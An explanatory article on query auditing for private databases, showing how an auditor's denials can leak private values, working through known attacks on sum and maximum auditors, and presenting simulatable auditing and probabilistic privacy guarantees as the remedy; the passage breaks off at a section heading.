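# Query auditing and the information that refusals reveal

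## How can a refusal give away an answer?

Query auditing is a method of protecting private records in a database that answers queries from outsiders. A query asks for a statistic, such as a sum, maximum or count, over a group of people. A part of the system called the auditor then decides whether to return the true figure or withhold it, which is called a denial. Researchers overlooked a weakness in this method for years. When the auditor's decision depends on the private data, anyone who sees the decision learns something about the data.

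A database needs an auditor because answers that are harmless separately can reveal private information when combined. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* gives the standard example. Someone who knows that Mr. X is in a medical database asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Each count covers a large group, but subtracting the second from the first shows whether Mr. X has the trait. An offline auditor checks for such disclosures only after the queries have been answered. An online auditor checks each new query together with all the earlier ones, and refuses to answer if the combined answers would reveal private information. But Dwork adds that the refusal "may itself be disclosive".

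### Three numbers with the sum 15

A short dialogue in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, illustrates this with three private numbers. Shmatikov credits the example to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. The auditor has to prevent compromise, which here means that the questioner works out one of the numbers exactly. The questioner asks for the sum and receives 15, which is a safe answer because it doesn't determine any of the three numbers. The questioner then asks for the largest number, and the auditor denies the query.

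Suppose an auditor refuses a query only when the answer would let the questioner work out one of the numbers. It has revealed that three numbers add up to 15, and it now refuses to reveal the largest. The numbers have an average of 5, so the largest is at least 5. If the numbers were 7, 4 and 4, the orders 4, 7, 4 and 4, 4, 7 would have the same sum and maximum. The questioner couldn't work out any of the numbers, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The same reordering works for every maximum above 5. The largest must therefore be exactly 5, which means all three numbers are 5. The refusal reveals the whole database, just as the answer "5" would have.

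A data set is consistent if its values agree with every answer so far. After the first answer, (7, 4, 4) and (5, 5, 5) are consistent, but (7, 7, 7) is not. The auditor checks which data sets would remain consistent after the next answer, and denies the query if they all agree on somebody's value. But after a denial, the questioner can run the same test on each consistent data set and rule out every one for which the auditor would have answered.

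A denial can also leak information later, when the questioner combines it with the answer to another query. Shmatikov's slides give a second example, also Nissim's, in which the numbers lie between 0 and 100 and compromise means narrowing one of them to a range about one unit wide. The questioner asks for the sum of the first two numbers, and the auditor denies the query. A sum in the middle would have been safe to give, so both numbers must lie between 0 and 1, or both between 99 and 100. The questioner then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers and receives 50. That answer reveals little on its own, but it rules out a second number near 99, so the first two numbers must lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50. An auditor that checks each new query only against past answers, and not against past denials, will miss this.

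*Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis at Stanford, reports that earlier work had overlooked the problem, and that an attacker could use some of the auditors proposed in that earlier work to expose a large share of the people in a database. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim published the problem in *Simulatable auditing* (2005), and the title of the 2013 journal version, *Denials leak information*, states the finding.

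### Does the questioner have to know the rule?

The inference about the three fives works only if the questioner knows when the auditor denies, but cryptography suggests that an auditor should not rely on keeping that rule secret. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system Kerckhoffs meant the tables, code books and devices, not the key. Too many people handle those things, and any of them might lose one in battle. In the modern version given in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the security of a cipher must rest on the choice of keys alone, and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. In auditing, the private data correspond to the key and the rule for denying corresponds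 to the cipher.

The mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* in 1949 and defended it as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". He also answered the objection that real attackers are often unsure which system they face, by noting that an attacker can assign a probability to each candidate system and carry on.

We can calculate how much protection a secret rule gives. If the three numbers are non-negative whole numbers, there are 136 ways for them to add up to 15, which we assume are equally likely. For a questioner who is certain of the rule, a denial raises the chance that all three are 5 from 1 in 136 to certainty. If the questioner instead gives even odds to a second possibility, that the auditor denies every maximum that follows a sum, whatever the data, the chance of three fives after the denial is only about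 1.5 percent. Hiding the rule therefore protects the data for a while. But if the questioner becomes 99 percent sure that the auditor looks at the data, the chance rises to 43 percent, and seeing the auditor answer a single such query removes the remaining doubt.

### When a refusal teaches nothing

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers all these cases. Write x for one possible state of the secret and P(x) for its probability just before the denial, with all earlier responses taken into account. Then

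P(x given denied) = P(denied given x) × P(x) / P(denied).

The denominator is the same for every x, so the new probability of x is proportional to P(denied given x) times P(x). In the example with the three numbers, P(denied given x) is 1 for (5, 5, 5) and 0 for every other candidate, so only (5, 5, 5) remains possible.

A denial therefore reveals nothing exactly when P(denied given x) is the same for every x still possible. If that probability is some constant c for every x, then the overall probability of a denial is also c, the two cancel, and each x keeps the probability it had. Conversely, if each x keeps its probability, then P(denied given x) must equal P(denied) for every x, so it is the same for all of them. Reyzin, in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, proves the same equivalence for ciphers, with "the eavesdropper saw this ciphertext" in place of "denied". Shannon called this property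 perfect secrecy.

The condition puts no limit on how often the auditor denies. One that denies everything meets it, and so does one that denies by the toss of a coin. What matters is what the auditor would have done had the data been different, and the questioner never gets to see that. (How to build a useful auditor that meets the condition is the subject of simulatable auditing, which comes later.)

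People easily forget that what an answer reveals depends on how the responder chooses it, as an old puzzle about three prisoners shows. Two of the prisoners a, b and c are to die, and a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will. The jailer says "b". Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities* that a's risk now depends on how the jailer chooses which name to give. If the jailer picks at random when both b and c are to die, a's risk is still two thirds. If the jailer instead avoids saying "c" whenever possible, a can infer from hearing "c" that b is safe and that a will certainly die. People often assume that either answer lowers a's risk to one half, because only two prisoners are left. That is correct only when the jailer was equally likely to give that answer in every case it leaves open, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that no way of choosing makes it correct for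 both names.

Most refusals fall between the extremes, because people and systems also decline to answer when they have nothing to hide. Shmatikov's slides present the database example alongside two witnesses who declined, on the advice of counsel, to answer questions from Congress: Oliver North, about the Iran-Contra arms deal, and David Duncan, a former partner at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. A lawyer might well give an innocent client the same advice, so a refusal is far from proof of guilt, but it is still some evidence unless innocent and guilty witnesses refuse equally often. Suppose, hypothetically, that witnesses with something to hide refuse 90 percent of the time and other witnesses 30 percent. A listener who initially saw a 10 percent chance that a witness had something to hide should raise that to 25 percent after a refusal.

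The condition also applies outside databases, for example to an official who refuses to confirm or deny a report only when the report is true, or to an AI system that declines a question only when the answer it would have given is dangerous.

### How much one refusal can carry

An auditor either answers or denies a query, so its decision reveals at most one bit of information on average, where a bit is what one learns from the toss of a fair coin. A single outcome can reveal more, because the information in it is minus log2 of its probability, which is larger for rarer outcomes. In the whole-number version of the example, the auditor denies in 1 case out of 136. A denial therefore reveals minus log2 of 1/136, or about 7.1 bits, which is enough to pick out one data set from all 136. The average over both outcomes is only about 0.06 bits, because in the other 135 cases the questioner learns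 only that the numbers are not all 5.

Sutera (2019), in *Information theory and coding*, shows the same imbalance with a game in which a player searches for a submarine hidden in one of 64 squares. A hit on the first shot gives 6 bits of information, while a miss gives 0.0227 bits.

Average leakage is the wrong measure of privacy risk. An auditor can leak an average of only 0.06 bits per decision and still fully expose the people whose data trigger a rare denial. Users want an auditor that seldom denies queries, but the rarer a denial is, the more it can reveal. Denying more often makes each denial less informative only if the extra denials fall on data for which answering would have been safe.

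### Values, existence and boundaries

So far, the questioner has known that a secret exists and has wanted to learn its value. Sometimes the secret's existence is itself sensitive. Shannon distinguished systems that hide a message's meaning from systems, such as invisible ink, that hide the message's existence. Kerckhoffs recounts that when the Earl of Somerset was tried for poisoning in seventeenth-century England, Chancellor Bacon counted it as a serious point against the earl that he wrote to friends in cipher, regardless of what the letters said.

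Web services such as GitHub, which hosts software projects, face this problem daily. GitHub lets its users keep projects private. If it answered strangers' requests with the web's standard code 403, "Forbidden", for private projects and 404, "Not Found", for unused names, a stranger could find out which private projects exist by trying names. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains that the service replies 404 in both cases to prevent this. This is called pooling, which means giving sensitive and harmless cases the same response so that the response does not reveal which is which. Pooling can also mislead legitimate users. Someone who owns a project but has logged in incorrectly also gets "Not Found", so the documentation advises users in this situation to check their credentials.

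Refusals can also reveal the rule that determines which queries are refused. Suppose a database refuses to count any group smaller than a secret minimum size, which is a whole number from 1 to 64. A questioner who asks about groups of known size, halving the remaining range each time, will find the minimum in six queries. Each refusal reveals only about one bit, because a refusal is about as likely as an answer. The questioner need not learn anything about any person in the database to find the minimum.

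A designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle loses nothing when outsiders find the boundary, because the design already assumes that they know it. Finding it does harm when the boundary is itself sensitive information, as it may be for an organisation whose list of forbidden subjects shows what it considers most dangerous.

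## How much can be learned from a database that denies unsafe queries?

An attacker who plans a series of queries can learn far more from denials than the few numbers in the examples so far. In 2005 Kenthapadi and colleagues described one attack that exposes about one entry in eight in a table of numbers of any size, and another that recovers almost an entire table of yes-or-no values. Both attacks succeed against auditors that work correctly, meaning that the answers they release never determine a private value.

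### What the early auditors checked

Every auditor needs to test whether a set of answers determines some private value. For sums, the test uses linear algebra. Each answer is an equation, such as d1 + d2 + d3 = 15, and the auditor looks for a combination of equations that isolates one entry. An equation that follows from earlier ones adds nothing, so for n people the auditor needs to keep at most n equations. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, described a practical way to condense the history of answered queries into finite storage and check it for compromise.

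Chin and Ozsoyoglu also showed that releasing as much information as possible without a compromise is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every case quickly. For example, if an auditor reveals the sum of ten salaries, it must deny the sum of any nine of them, because subtraction would give the tenth. If it denies the total instead, it can safely answer nine of the ten sums over nine people. Which choice is better depends on later queries, and an auditor that answers queries in order of arrival must choose before those queries arrive.

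*Security problems on inference control for SUM, MAX, and MIN queries* (Chin, 1986) extended the analysis to maximum and minimum queries. The test for maximums uses each entry's ceiling, which is the smallest maximum reported for any group that contains the entry. If the larger of entries 1 and 2 is 9, and the larger of entries 1 and 3 is 4, then entry 1 has a ceiling of 4, so entry 2 must be 9. According to a theorem by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan, presented by Shmatikov, the answers determine an entry exactly when it is the only entry in some group with a ceiling equal to that group's maximum.

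Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan also studied Boolean data, in which every entry is 0 or 1. Sums that are safe for real numbers can expose Boolean entries. Shmatikov's slides give an example with three equations: x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. These have infinitely many real solutions but only one Boolean solution. The last two equations make x and y equal, and they can't both be 1 because the first sum would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0, and w and z are 1.

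Kleinberg and colleagues proved that checking Boolean sums for such disclosures is coNP-complete, so here too nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) gives a short proof based on a puzzle already known to be hard. The puzzle is to decide, given a list of triples of bits, whether some assignment puts exactly one 1 in each triple. The proof adds an extra bit that belongs to no triple. If the puzzle has a solution, the extra bit can be either 0 or 1. If it has no solution, the extra bit counts as determined, by the convention that contradictory answers determine everything. A fast auditor could therefore solve the puzzle by checking whether the extra bit is determined.

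Shmatikov also describes a test from Kleinberg and colleagues that takes less computation. Suppose every entry has a partner with the opposite value that appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't determine either entry. An auditor that relies on this test denies some safe queries.

### From checking afterwards to checking in advance

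An offline auditor applies such a test to a finished list of queries and answers. A simple online auditor runs the same test each time a new query arrives. It computes the true answer privately and tests the list with the new query and answer added. If the longer list is safe, it releases the answer, and otherwise it denies the query. The released answers then pass the test at every stage, but the test does not account for what the denials reveal.

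This reasoning leaves out who sees the result of the test. The database's owner sees it in offline auditing, but in online auditing the questioner sees it too, as an answer or a denial, and the auditor may have used the hidden answer to decide which to give. Auditing sums of unrestricted real numbers is an exception, because that test depends only on which groups the questioner asked about. The two attacks that Kenthapadi and colleagues described show how much the result can reveal.

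### One entry in eight from maximum queries

Suppose a database has public names and private salaries, and no two people earn the same amount. The attacker divides the names into groups of four and asks for the highest salary in each group. The auditor answers because any of the four people could be the top earner. In one group the salaries are 12, 31, 7 and 20 thousand, so the answer is 31 thousand.

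The attacker then drops one of the four people at random and asks for the highest salary among the other three. If the dropped person earns 31, the true answer is 20. Giving that answer would prove that the dropped person is the top earner, so the auditor denies the query. If the dropped person earns less, the answer is 31 again. That leaves three possible top earners, so the auditor gives the answer. The attacker can therefore infer from a denial that the dropped person earns 31.

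If the auditor answers, the attacker drops another person at random and asks about the remaining two. A denial now means that the person just dropped earns 31. If the auditor answers again, the attacker gives up on this group, because the auditor would deny a query about a single person regardless of the data.

The chance of dropping the top earner on the first attempt is 1/4. The attacker needs another attempt in the remaining 3/4 of cases, and it succeeds with probability 1/3. The overall chance of success is

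1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2.

The attacker thus learns one salary in half of the groups, which is one eighth of all salaries because each group has four people. In a table of 8,000 people, the attacker would learn about 1,000 salaries with about 5,500 queries.

This method exposes the largest share of entries when the groups have four people. With groups of k people, an attacker who keeps dropping people until two remain finds the top earner with probability 1 − 2/k. The share of all entries exposed is that probability divided by k, or (k − 2)/k². This is 1/9 for groups of three, 1/8 for groups of four and 3/25 for groups of five, and it keeps falling for larger groups.

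The attack quantifies Kenthapadi's warning about earlier auditors. It requires no outside knowledge of anyone's salary and doesn't depend on a favorable ordering of the names, because the attacker chooses at random whom to drop.

### Almost everything from yes-or-no data

Boolean data can leak even more. Kenthapadi and colleagues credit the following attack to a 2003 paper by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim. The attacker puts the entries in a row and asks for the sum of each neighbouring pair, starting with entries 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and so on. A sum of 0 or 2 would reveal both entries, so the auditor denies those queries and answers only when the sum is 1. The attacker can therefore infer that two neighbours are equal when the query is denied and different when it is answered.

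After n − 1 queries, the attacker knows whether each entry equals the next one, so the first entry determines all the others. Only two data sets remain possible, the real one and its complement, with the 0s and 1s swapped.

Suppose the five entries are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The attacker's four queries bring these responses:

| Entries in the query | True sum | Response | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
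| 1 and 2 | 2 | Denied | Equal |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | Different |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | Denied | Equal |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | Different |

The candidates are 11001 and 00110. The sum of all five entries would distinguish them, since it is 3 for the first and 2 for the second. But the auditor has already revealed that entries 2 and 3 add up to 1, and so do entries 4 and 5. A total of 3 would therefore prove that entry 1 is 1, so the auditor denies the query. This denial doesn't help the attacker, because the auditor would also deny the query if the total were 2, which would prove that entry 1 is 0.

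The sum of entries 1, 3 and 5 works better. It is 2 if the entries are 11001 and 1 if they are 00110, and no earlier answer links any of these three entries to another. Three arrangements of bits sum to 2, so the auditor considers the query safe and answers it, and the attacker then knows all five entries.

A further query of this kind exists whenever the auditor has denied at least two of the pair queries and answered at least one. The denials divide the row into at least three stretches, and no answer connects one stretch to another. The attacker picks one entry from each of three stretches so that the three are not all equal. This is possible because a stretch that contains an answered pair contains both a 0 and a 1. The sum of the three entries is then 1 in one candidate and 2 in the other, and it passes the auditor's test. In all other cases, any sum that would distinguish the two candidates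 would also determine an entry from the answers alone, so the auditor denies it.

For n random bits, where n is at least 3, the condition fails with probability (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁻¹. This is 37.5 percent for five entries and about 1 in 25,000 for twenty. Even when it fails, the attacker has narrowed 2ⁿ possible data sets to two.

The cautious test from Kleinberg and colleagues doesn't remove the leak. Suppose the attacker first asks for the sum of two entries, and the rest of the table contains both zeros and ones. The two entries can be each other's partners only if their values differ. If the values are equal, the auditor denies the query, and the attacker learns from the denial that they are equal.

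### Can the auditor keep track of its own denials?

Some denials do no harm until the attacker combines them with a later answer. In Nissim's interval example, the auditor denied the sum of the first two entries, each between 0 and 100, and then revealed that the second and third add up to 50. The ranges the attacker learns depend on what counts as a compromise. If the denied sum s is at most 100, each of the two entries lies between 0 and s, a range of width s. If s is larger, each lies between s − 100 and 100, a range of width 200 − s.

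Shmatikov's slide defines a breach as learning an entry "± 1". If this means a range one unit wide, the auditor denies sums of 1 or less and sums of 199 or more, and the slide's endpoints are correct (0 to 1 for the first two entries, 49 to 50 for the third). If it means an error of up to one unit in either direction, the range is two units wide, and the auditor denies sums of 2 or less and sums of 198 or more. A denial then reveals that the first two entries are both between 0 and 2 or both between 98 and 100, and the answer of 50 leaves the first two between 0 and 2 and the third between 48 and 50.

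On either reading, the denial alone doesn't meet the definition of a breach, because it leaves one range at each end of the scale. An auditor could block the later answer by recording what its denial revealed and using that information to check later queries. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an auditor that does this by deriving everything a questioner could infer from each denial. The method covers sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics, and uses convex optimisation, a family of efficient techniques for finding the best solution under constraints.

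Keeping track of past denials is not enough to protect the data. In the attack on maximums, the denial itself exposes the top earner, so there is no later query to block. In the Boolean attack, remembering denials would not change the auditor's response to any of the pair queries. The auditor would block only the final query, after the attacker had already narrowed the table to two candidates.

The Boolean case also shows that a strict definition of compromise can miss a large loss of privacy. When only two candidate databases remain and they differ in every entry, each entry could still be 0 or 1, so none counts as exposed. But an attacker who learns one entry from another source can then work out all the others. Jonsson and Krokhin study a broader test, which checks whether the answers have narrowed an entry to at most K values, but it doesn't help with bits because an entry that isn't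 exposed can still take both possible values.

### Why random denials don't help

Another possible repair is to deny some safe queries at random, so that a denial no longer proves that the answer would have been unsafe. Suppose the auditor denies every unsafe query and half of the safe ones. In the attack on maximums, the first person the attacker drops has a 25 percent chance of being the top earner, and a denial raises this chance only to 40 percent.

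But the attacker can repeat the query. The auditor will probably release a safe answer within a few attempts, and it will always deny an unsafe one. After five denials in a row, the chance that the dropped person is the top earner is about 91 percent, and after ten it is 99.7 percent.

An auditor that issues random denials could store its first decision on a query and repeat it whenever the query is asked again. The attacker would then reword the query. "Everyone over 35" and "everyone aged 36 or more" describe the same people if the database records ages in whole years. If the query language is rich enough, no algorithm can recognise every pair of equivalent queries. Dwork points out this difficulty for systems that add random noise to answers, where an attacker can average out the noise by asking the same thing repeatedly.

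Rewording works even if the attacker must list the people in each query by name. Suppose the highest salary in one group of four is 31, and the auditor has already revealed that the highest in another group of four is 25. The attacker drops someone from the first group and adds one or more people from the second. None of the added people can earn 31, so the query still tests whether the dropped person is the top earner. But it names a different set of people, so the auditor has no stored decision for it and makes a new random choice. The four people in the second group can be added in fifteen different combinations.

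Denying safe queries more often only makes the attacker ask more variations. An auditor that always denies a query when the answer is unsafe must also always deny it when the answer is safe, or its denials will reveal information.

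## When does a denial reveal nothing?

A denial reveals nothing if the questioner could have predicted it from what they already knew. Kenthapadi and colleagues used this observation to design simulatable auditing. An auditor is simulatable if its decision to answer or deny query t depends only on queries 1 to t, the responses to queries 1 to t − 1, and possibly the public distribution of the data, such as the national distribution of salaries. The auditor looks up the true answer to query t only after deciding to release it, so the answer can't affect the decision.

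The name refers to a copy of the auditor that the questioner could run themselves. Shmatikov's slides show the auditor next to a "simulator" that receives the queries and the past answers but has no access to the database. If the simulator makes the same decisions as the auditor, those decisions reveal nothing about the data beyond what the past answers already revealed.

### The proof

Write h for the history so far, meaning all earlier queries and responses, and q for the new query. A simulatable auditor computes its decision with some function f of h and q, where f is 1 for a denial and 0 for an answer. For every data set x that could have produced the history,

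P(denied given x and h) = f(h, q).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so a denial is equally likely for every data set still possible, which is the condition for it to reveal nothing. The same argument applies to every earlier query, so the questioner learns only what the released answers reveal. An auditor may also toss coins, as long as the tosses are independent of the data. In that case f is a number between 0 and 1, and the proof doesn't change.

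A simulatable auditor can safely ignore its past denials because they reveal no information. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes keeping a record of what can be inferred from denials, but a simulatable auditor doesn't need one.

This style of proof comes from cryptography. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To show that a protocol has this property, cryptographers describe a simulator that lacks the secret but produces conversations that look just like the real ones. A listener who could have produced the conversation alone can't have learned the secret from it. Cryptographers normally use the simulator only in the proof, but anyone who knows an auditor's rule can actually run the simulator for that auditor.

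The proof covers denials and says nothing about the answers. An auditor that answers every query is simulatable too, and it protects nobody.

### Checking every consistent data set

To make the answers safe as well, the auditor considers every data set consistent with the past answers and computes the answer that the new query would have on each. If releasing any of these answers would cause a compromise, the auditor denies the query. The real data set is among those it checks, so no answer it releases can cause a compromise. Answering a query that fails this test would risk a compromise, because the auditor's decision can't depend on which of the consistent data sets is the real one.

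In the example of three numbers that add up to 15, the auditor denies the query for the largest number whether the numbers are 5, 5 and 5 or 7, 4 and 4, because (5, 5, 5) is always a consistent data set. The questioner can predict this denial and so learns nothing from it. The same happens with any sum over two or more people, because the entries might all be equal. If the questioner instead learns first that the largest number is 7, the auditor denies the sum, because all three numbers might be 7 and a sum of 21 would prove it.

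The rule also stops both attacks that motivated it. After revealing that the highest of four salaries is 31 thousand, the auditor always denies a query for the highest salary among three of the four, because the fourth person might be the top earner and the answer would then prove it. It can still answer the same query about two of the four. If the answer is 31 thousand, either of the two might be the top earner, and if it is lower, either of the other two might be. In the Boolean attack, the auditor denies every sum of two neighbours, since both might be 0.

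Computer security researchers reached the same rule from a different starting point. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, by Mardziel, Hicks and Srivatsa, gives the example of a 24-year-old who wants to keep a website less than 15 percent certain of their age. The website asks whether the user is between 24 and 30. Suppose a "yes" would make the website more than 15 percent certain that the user is 24, but not that the user is any other age. A system that checks the limit only for the user's true age would answer the query for a 27-year-old and reject it for a 24-year-old, so the rejection would reveal the user's age. The paper's solution is to check the limit for every possible age, so that the system rejects the query for the 27-year-old too.

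### An auditor for maximum queries

When the entries are real numbers, infinitely many data sets are consistent with the past answers, so the auditor can't test them one at a time. But two data sets that give the same answer to the new query also give the same result in the test, so the auditor needs to check only the possible answers. For maximum queries, a handful of these answers represent all the rest.

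The auditor by Kenthapadi and colleagues uses the ceilings described earlier, which are upper bounds on the entries. An entry is extreme for a query if it belongs to the group and its ceiling equals the reported maximum. Only extreme entries can have the maximum value, since all the others must be lower. The rest follows from counting them:

- If some query has no extreme entry, the answers contradict each other. If every query has at least one, the answers are consistent, because setting each entry to its ceiling reproduces them all.
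- If some query has exactly one extreme entry, the answers expose that entry, by the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. If every query has at least two, the answers expose nobody.

These rules assume that entries can be any real numbers and that two entries may be equal.

When a new query arrives, the auditor tests trial answers. For each one, it lowers the ceiling of anyone in the new group whose ceiling is higher than that answer, then recounts the extreme entries for every query, including the new one. If any trial answer is consistent with the past answers and would expose somebody, the auditor denies the query. Otherwise, it looks up the true maximum and releases it.

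Suppose l past queries share at least one person with the new one, and the auditor sorts their answers from lowest to highest. The test result depends only on whether the trial answer is below, equal to or above the ceiling of each person in the new group, and each ceiling is one of the l past answers or doesn't exist. All trial answers between two neighbouring past answers therefore give the same result, so one per gap is enough. The auditor tries the l past answers themselves, one value in each of the l − 1 gaps between them, one value below the lowest and one above the highest, which makes l + (l − 1) + 2 = 2l + 1 trial answers. If the past answers were 8 and 10, for example, the auditor could try 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11.

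For each trial, the auditor goes through the members of every group queried so far. Query t needs at most 2t − 1 trials, so the running time grows at most in proportion to t times the combined size of all the groups. If each group has 50 people, the hundredth query needs at most 199 trials with 5,000 memberships each, or about a million steps.

### Five entries and three queries

Suppose a database has five entries, and the questioner has learned that the largest is 10. In the second query, the questioner asks for the largest of entries 1, 2 and 3, and in the third, for the larger of entries 3 and 4. The auditor's decision on the third query depends on the answer to the second.

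If the second answer was 10, every entry has a ceiling of 10. The auditor tries 9, 10 and 11 as possible answers to the third query. If the answer is 9, entries 3 and 4 get a ceiling of 9. Entries 1, 2 and 5 are then extreme for the first query, entries 1 and 2 for the second, and entries 3 and 4 for the third, so nobody is exposed. If the answer is 10, every ceiling stays at 10 and each query again has at least two extreme entries. An answer of 11 is impossible. The auditor therefore answers the third query.

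If the second answer was 8, entries 1, 2 and 3 have a ceiling of 8, while entries 4 and 5 have a ceiling of 10. The five trials now give these results:

| Trial answer to the third query | Consistent with the past answers? | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Entry 5 is 10 |
| 8 | Yes | Entry 5 is 10 |
| 9 | Yes | Entry 4 is 9 and entry 5 is 10 |
| 10 | Yes | Entry 4 is 10 |
| 11 | No | |

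The auditor denies the query. The denial depends on the 8, but the questioner already has it and could have filled in the same table before asking.

The example also shows why the auditor must know whether ties are possible. If all five entries were known to be different, two answers of 10 would show that the largest entry was among the first three, and a third answer of 10 would prove that it was entry 3. An auditor for data without ties would have to deny the third query in both cases.

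### Why exact disclosure is a poor test

The auditor for maximums prevents a questioner from working out a value exactly, but not from coming very close. Suppose a questioner learns that the highest of ten salaries is 50,001 and the lowest is 50,000. The questioner then knows every salary to within one unit of currency. Under the exact definition this isn't a compromise, because any of the ten people could have the highest salary and any could have the lowest.

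Li, Wang and colleagues proposed treating a value as compromised when it can be confined to a sufficiently narrow interval. This covers the ten salaries, but it makes auditing harder. They found the task intractable when the data are whole numbers with known bounds. For bounded real numbers, it takes polynomial time, but the calculations are complicated. An interval also doesn't show how probable the values within it are. A salary that could be anywhere between 20,000 and 200,000 might have a 99 percent chance of being between 50,000 and 51,000.

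Known bounds cause a more serious problem for a simulatable auditor. If every entry lies between 0 and 1, the sum of any group could equal the size of the group, which would prove that every entry in it is 1. Because at least one consistent data set would be compromised, the auditor has to deny every sum query, including the first. Using intervals in place of exact values doesn't help. The auditor must even deny the opening query about three numbers if the questioner knows that the numbers can't be negative, because a sum of 0 would reveal them all. Maximum queries have the same problem when the data have a lower limit, since a maximum equal to that limit would expose the whole group.

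Shmatikov's slides also note that bounded data always fail such a test, and conclude that the auditor should consider the actual values. But when an auditor considers the actual values, its denials can leak information. The solution is to consider how unlikely the problematic data sets are. For example, twenty random bits all equal 1 only about once in a million cases, but the exact definition makes the auditor deny their sum in every other case too.

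### A limit on how far probabilities may move

Kenthapadi (2006) describes a probabilistic notion of partial compromise as a way around these limitations. It assumes that the questioner starts with the public distribution of the data, which gives each entry some probability of lying in any interval J. The released answers change this probability. They are safe if, for every entry and every interval that counts, the ratio of the new probability to the old one stays within fixed limits:

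1 − λ ≤ P(entry in J given the answers) / P(entry in J) ≤ 1/(1 − λ).

The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ gives stricter protection. With λ = 0.2, the ratio must stay between 0.8 and 1.25, so if an interval had a 10 percent chance of containing someone's value, that chance must stay between 8 and 12.5 percent. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one, because learning that a person's income is almost certainly not in some range can also be harmful.

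A second number, α, excludes very small intervals by counting only those whose original probability is at least 1/α. Without this exclusion, no maximum query would be safe for data between 0 and 1, since an answer of 0.99 reduces the probability of the interval above 0.99 to zero. Answers that confine a value to a tiny range still count as a compromise. If that range lies inside an interval with an original probability of 10 percent, the interval's probability rises to 100 percent and the ratio is 10.

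Kenthapadi and colleagues define privacy through a game between an attacker and the auditor. The data are drawn at random from the public distribution. In each of at most T rounds, the attacker chooses a query, possibly based on earlier responses, and the auditor answers or denies it. The attacker wins if any ratio goes outside the limits. An auditor is (λ, δ, α, T)-private if no attacker wins with a probability above δ. This probability is taken over the random data and any coin tosses by either player.

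The game therefore allows a small probability of failure, which the exact definition did not. An auditor can now answer a query even if one in a million possible answers would be harmful. The limits apply to probabilities conditioned only on the answers, which is enough because a simulatable auditor's denials reveal no information. If denials did reveal information, the ratios would understate what the attacker knows.

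### An auditor for sums

Suppose each entry is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With three people, the possible data sets fill a cube, with one dimension for each entry. If an answer reveals that the three entries sum to 1.5, the data sets that remain possible form a hexagonal slice through the middle of the cube. With more people and more answers, the possible data sets form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions.

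Probabilities in such a shape are proportions of its volume (or of its area, for the hexagon). The chance that the first entry is between 0.9 and 1 is the area of the part of the hexagon where this is true, divided by the whole area, which comes to 7.3 percent. The chance was 10 percent before the answer, so the ratio is 0.73, below the limit of 0.8 for λ = 0.2. An answer of 1.5 is therefore unsafe when α is 10. Sums further from the middle change the probabilities even more, so the auditor would deny a sum over only three people.

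In larger databases, nobody knows a fast way to compute these volumes exactly. Randomised algorithms can estimate them by wandering through the polytope in many small random steps, and the same technique picks data sets at random from those still possible. The auditor by Kenthapadi and colleagues uses both. For each new query, it works as follows:

1. It draws a large number of random data sets that are consistent with the answers released so far.
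2. For each of these, it computes the sum that the new query would have.
3. It adds this hypothetical answer to the real past answers and uses volume estimates to check whether all the ratios would stay within the limits.
4. It denies the query if more than a fraction δ/2T of the sampled data sets fail the check, and otherwise releases the true sum.

The auditor uses the real data only after it has decided to answer, so it is simulatable. A questioner running the same program with different random numbers would occasionally reach a different decision on a borderline query, but the probability of a denial is the same for every data set that is still possible, as the proof requires.

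The threshold comes from dividing the permitted failure probability δ among the T rounds, so that each round gets δ/T. The auditor can answer if the true chance of an unsafe answer is at most δ/T, but must almost always deny if the chance is higher. The lower threshold of δ/2T leaves room for sampling error, and with enough samples the auditor wrongly answers a query above δ/T with probability at most δ/T. In either case, the attacker wins a given round with probability at most δ/T, so the chance of winning in any of the T rounds is at most δ. This bound also covers an attacker who repeats a borderline query hoping for a lucky decision, since each attempt uses up a round. The volume estimates also contain errors, so the auditor must test against slightly stricter limits than it guarantees.

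For 100 rounds and δ = 0.05, each round gets a failure probability of 0.0005 and the threshold is 0.00025. The Chernoff bound, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that about 122,000 samples per query are enough. The auditor denies the query if more than 30 of them fail. Each sample needs its own volume estimates, so this auditor is much slower than the one for maximums, although its running time is still polynomial in the number of entries.

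With λ = 0.2 and α = 10, the sum of a large group is safe if its average lies between about 0.46 and 0.54. The average of 100 random entries falls outside this range about 17 percent of the time, so the auditor denies a query about 100 people. For a group of somewhat more than 700 people, that chance drops below 0.00025, and the auditor answers. If the questioner then asks for the same sum without one person, subtraction would give that person's exact value whatever the data, so all the samples fail and the auditor denies the query.

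### What the guarantee depends on

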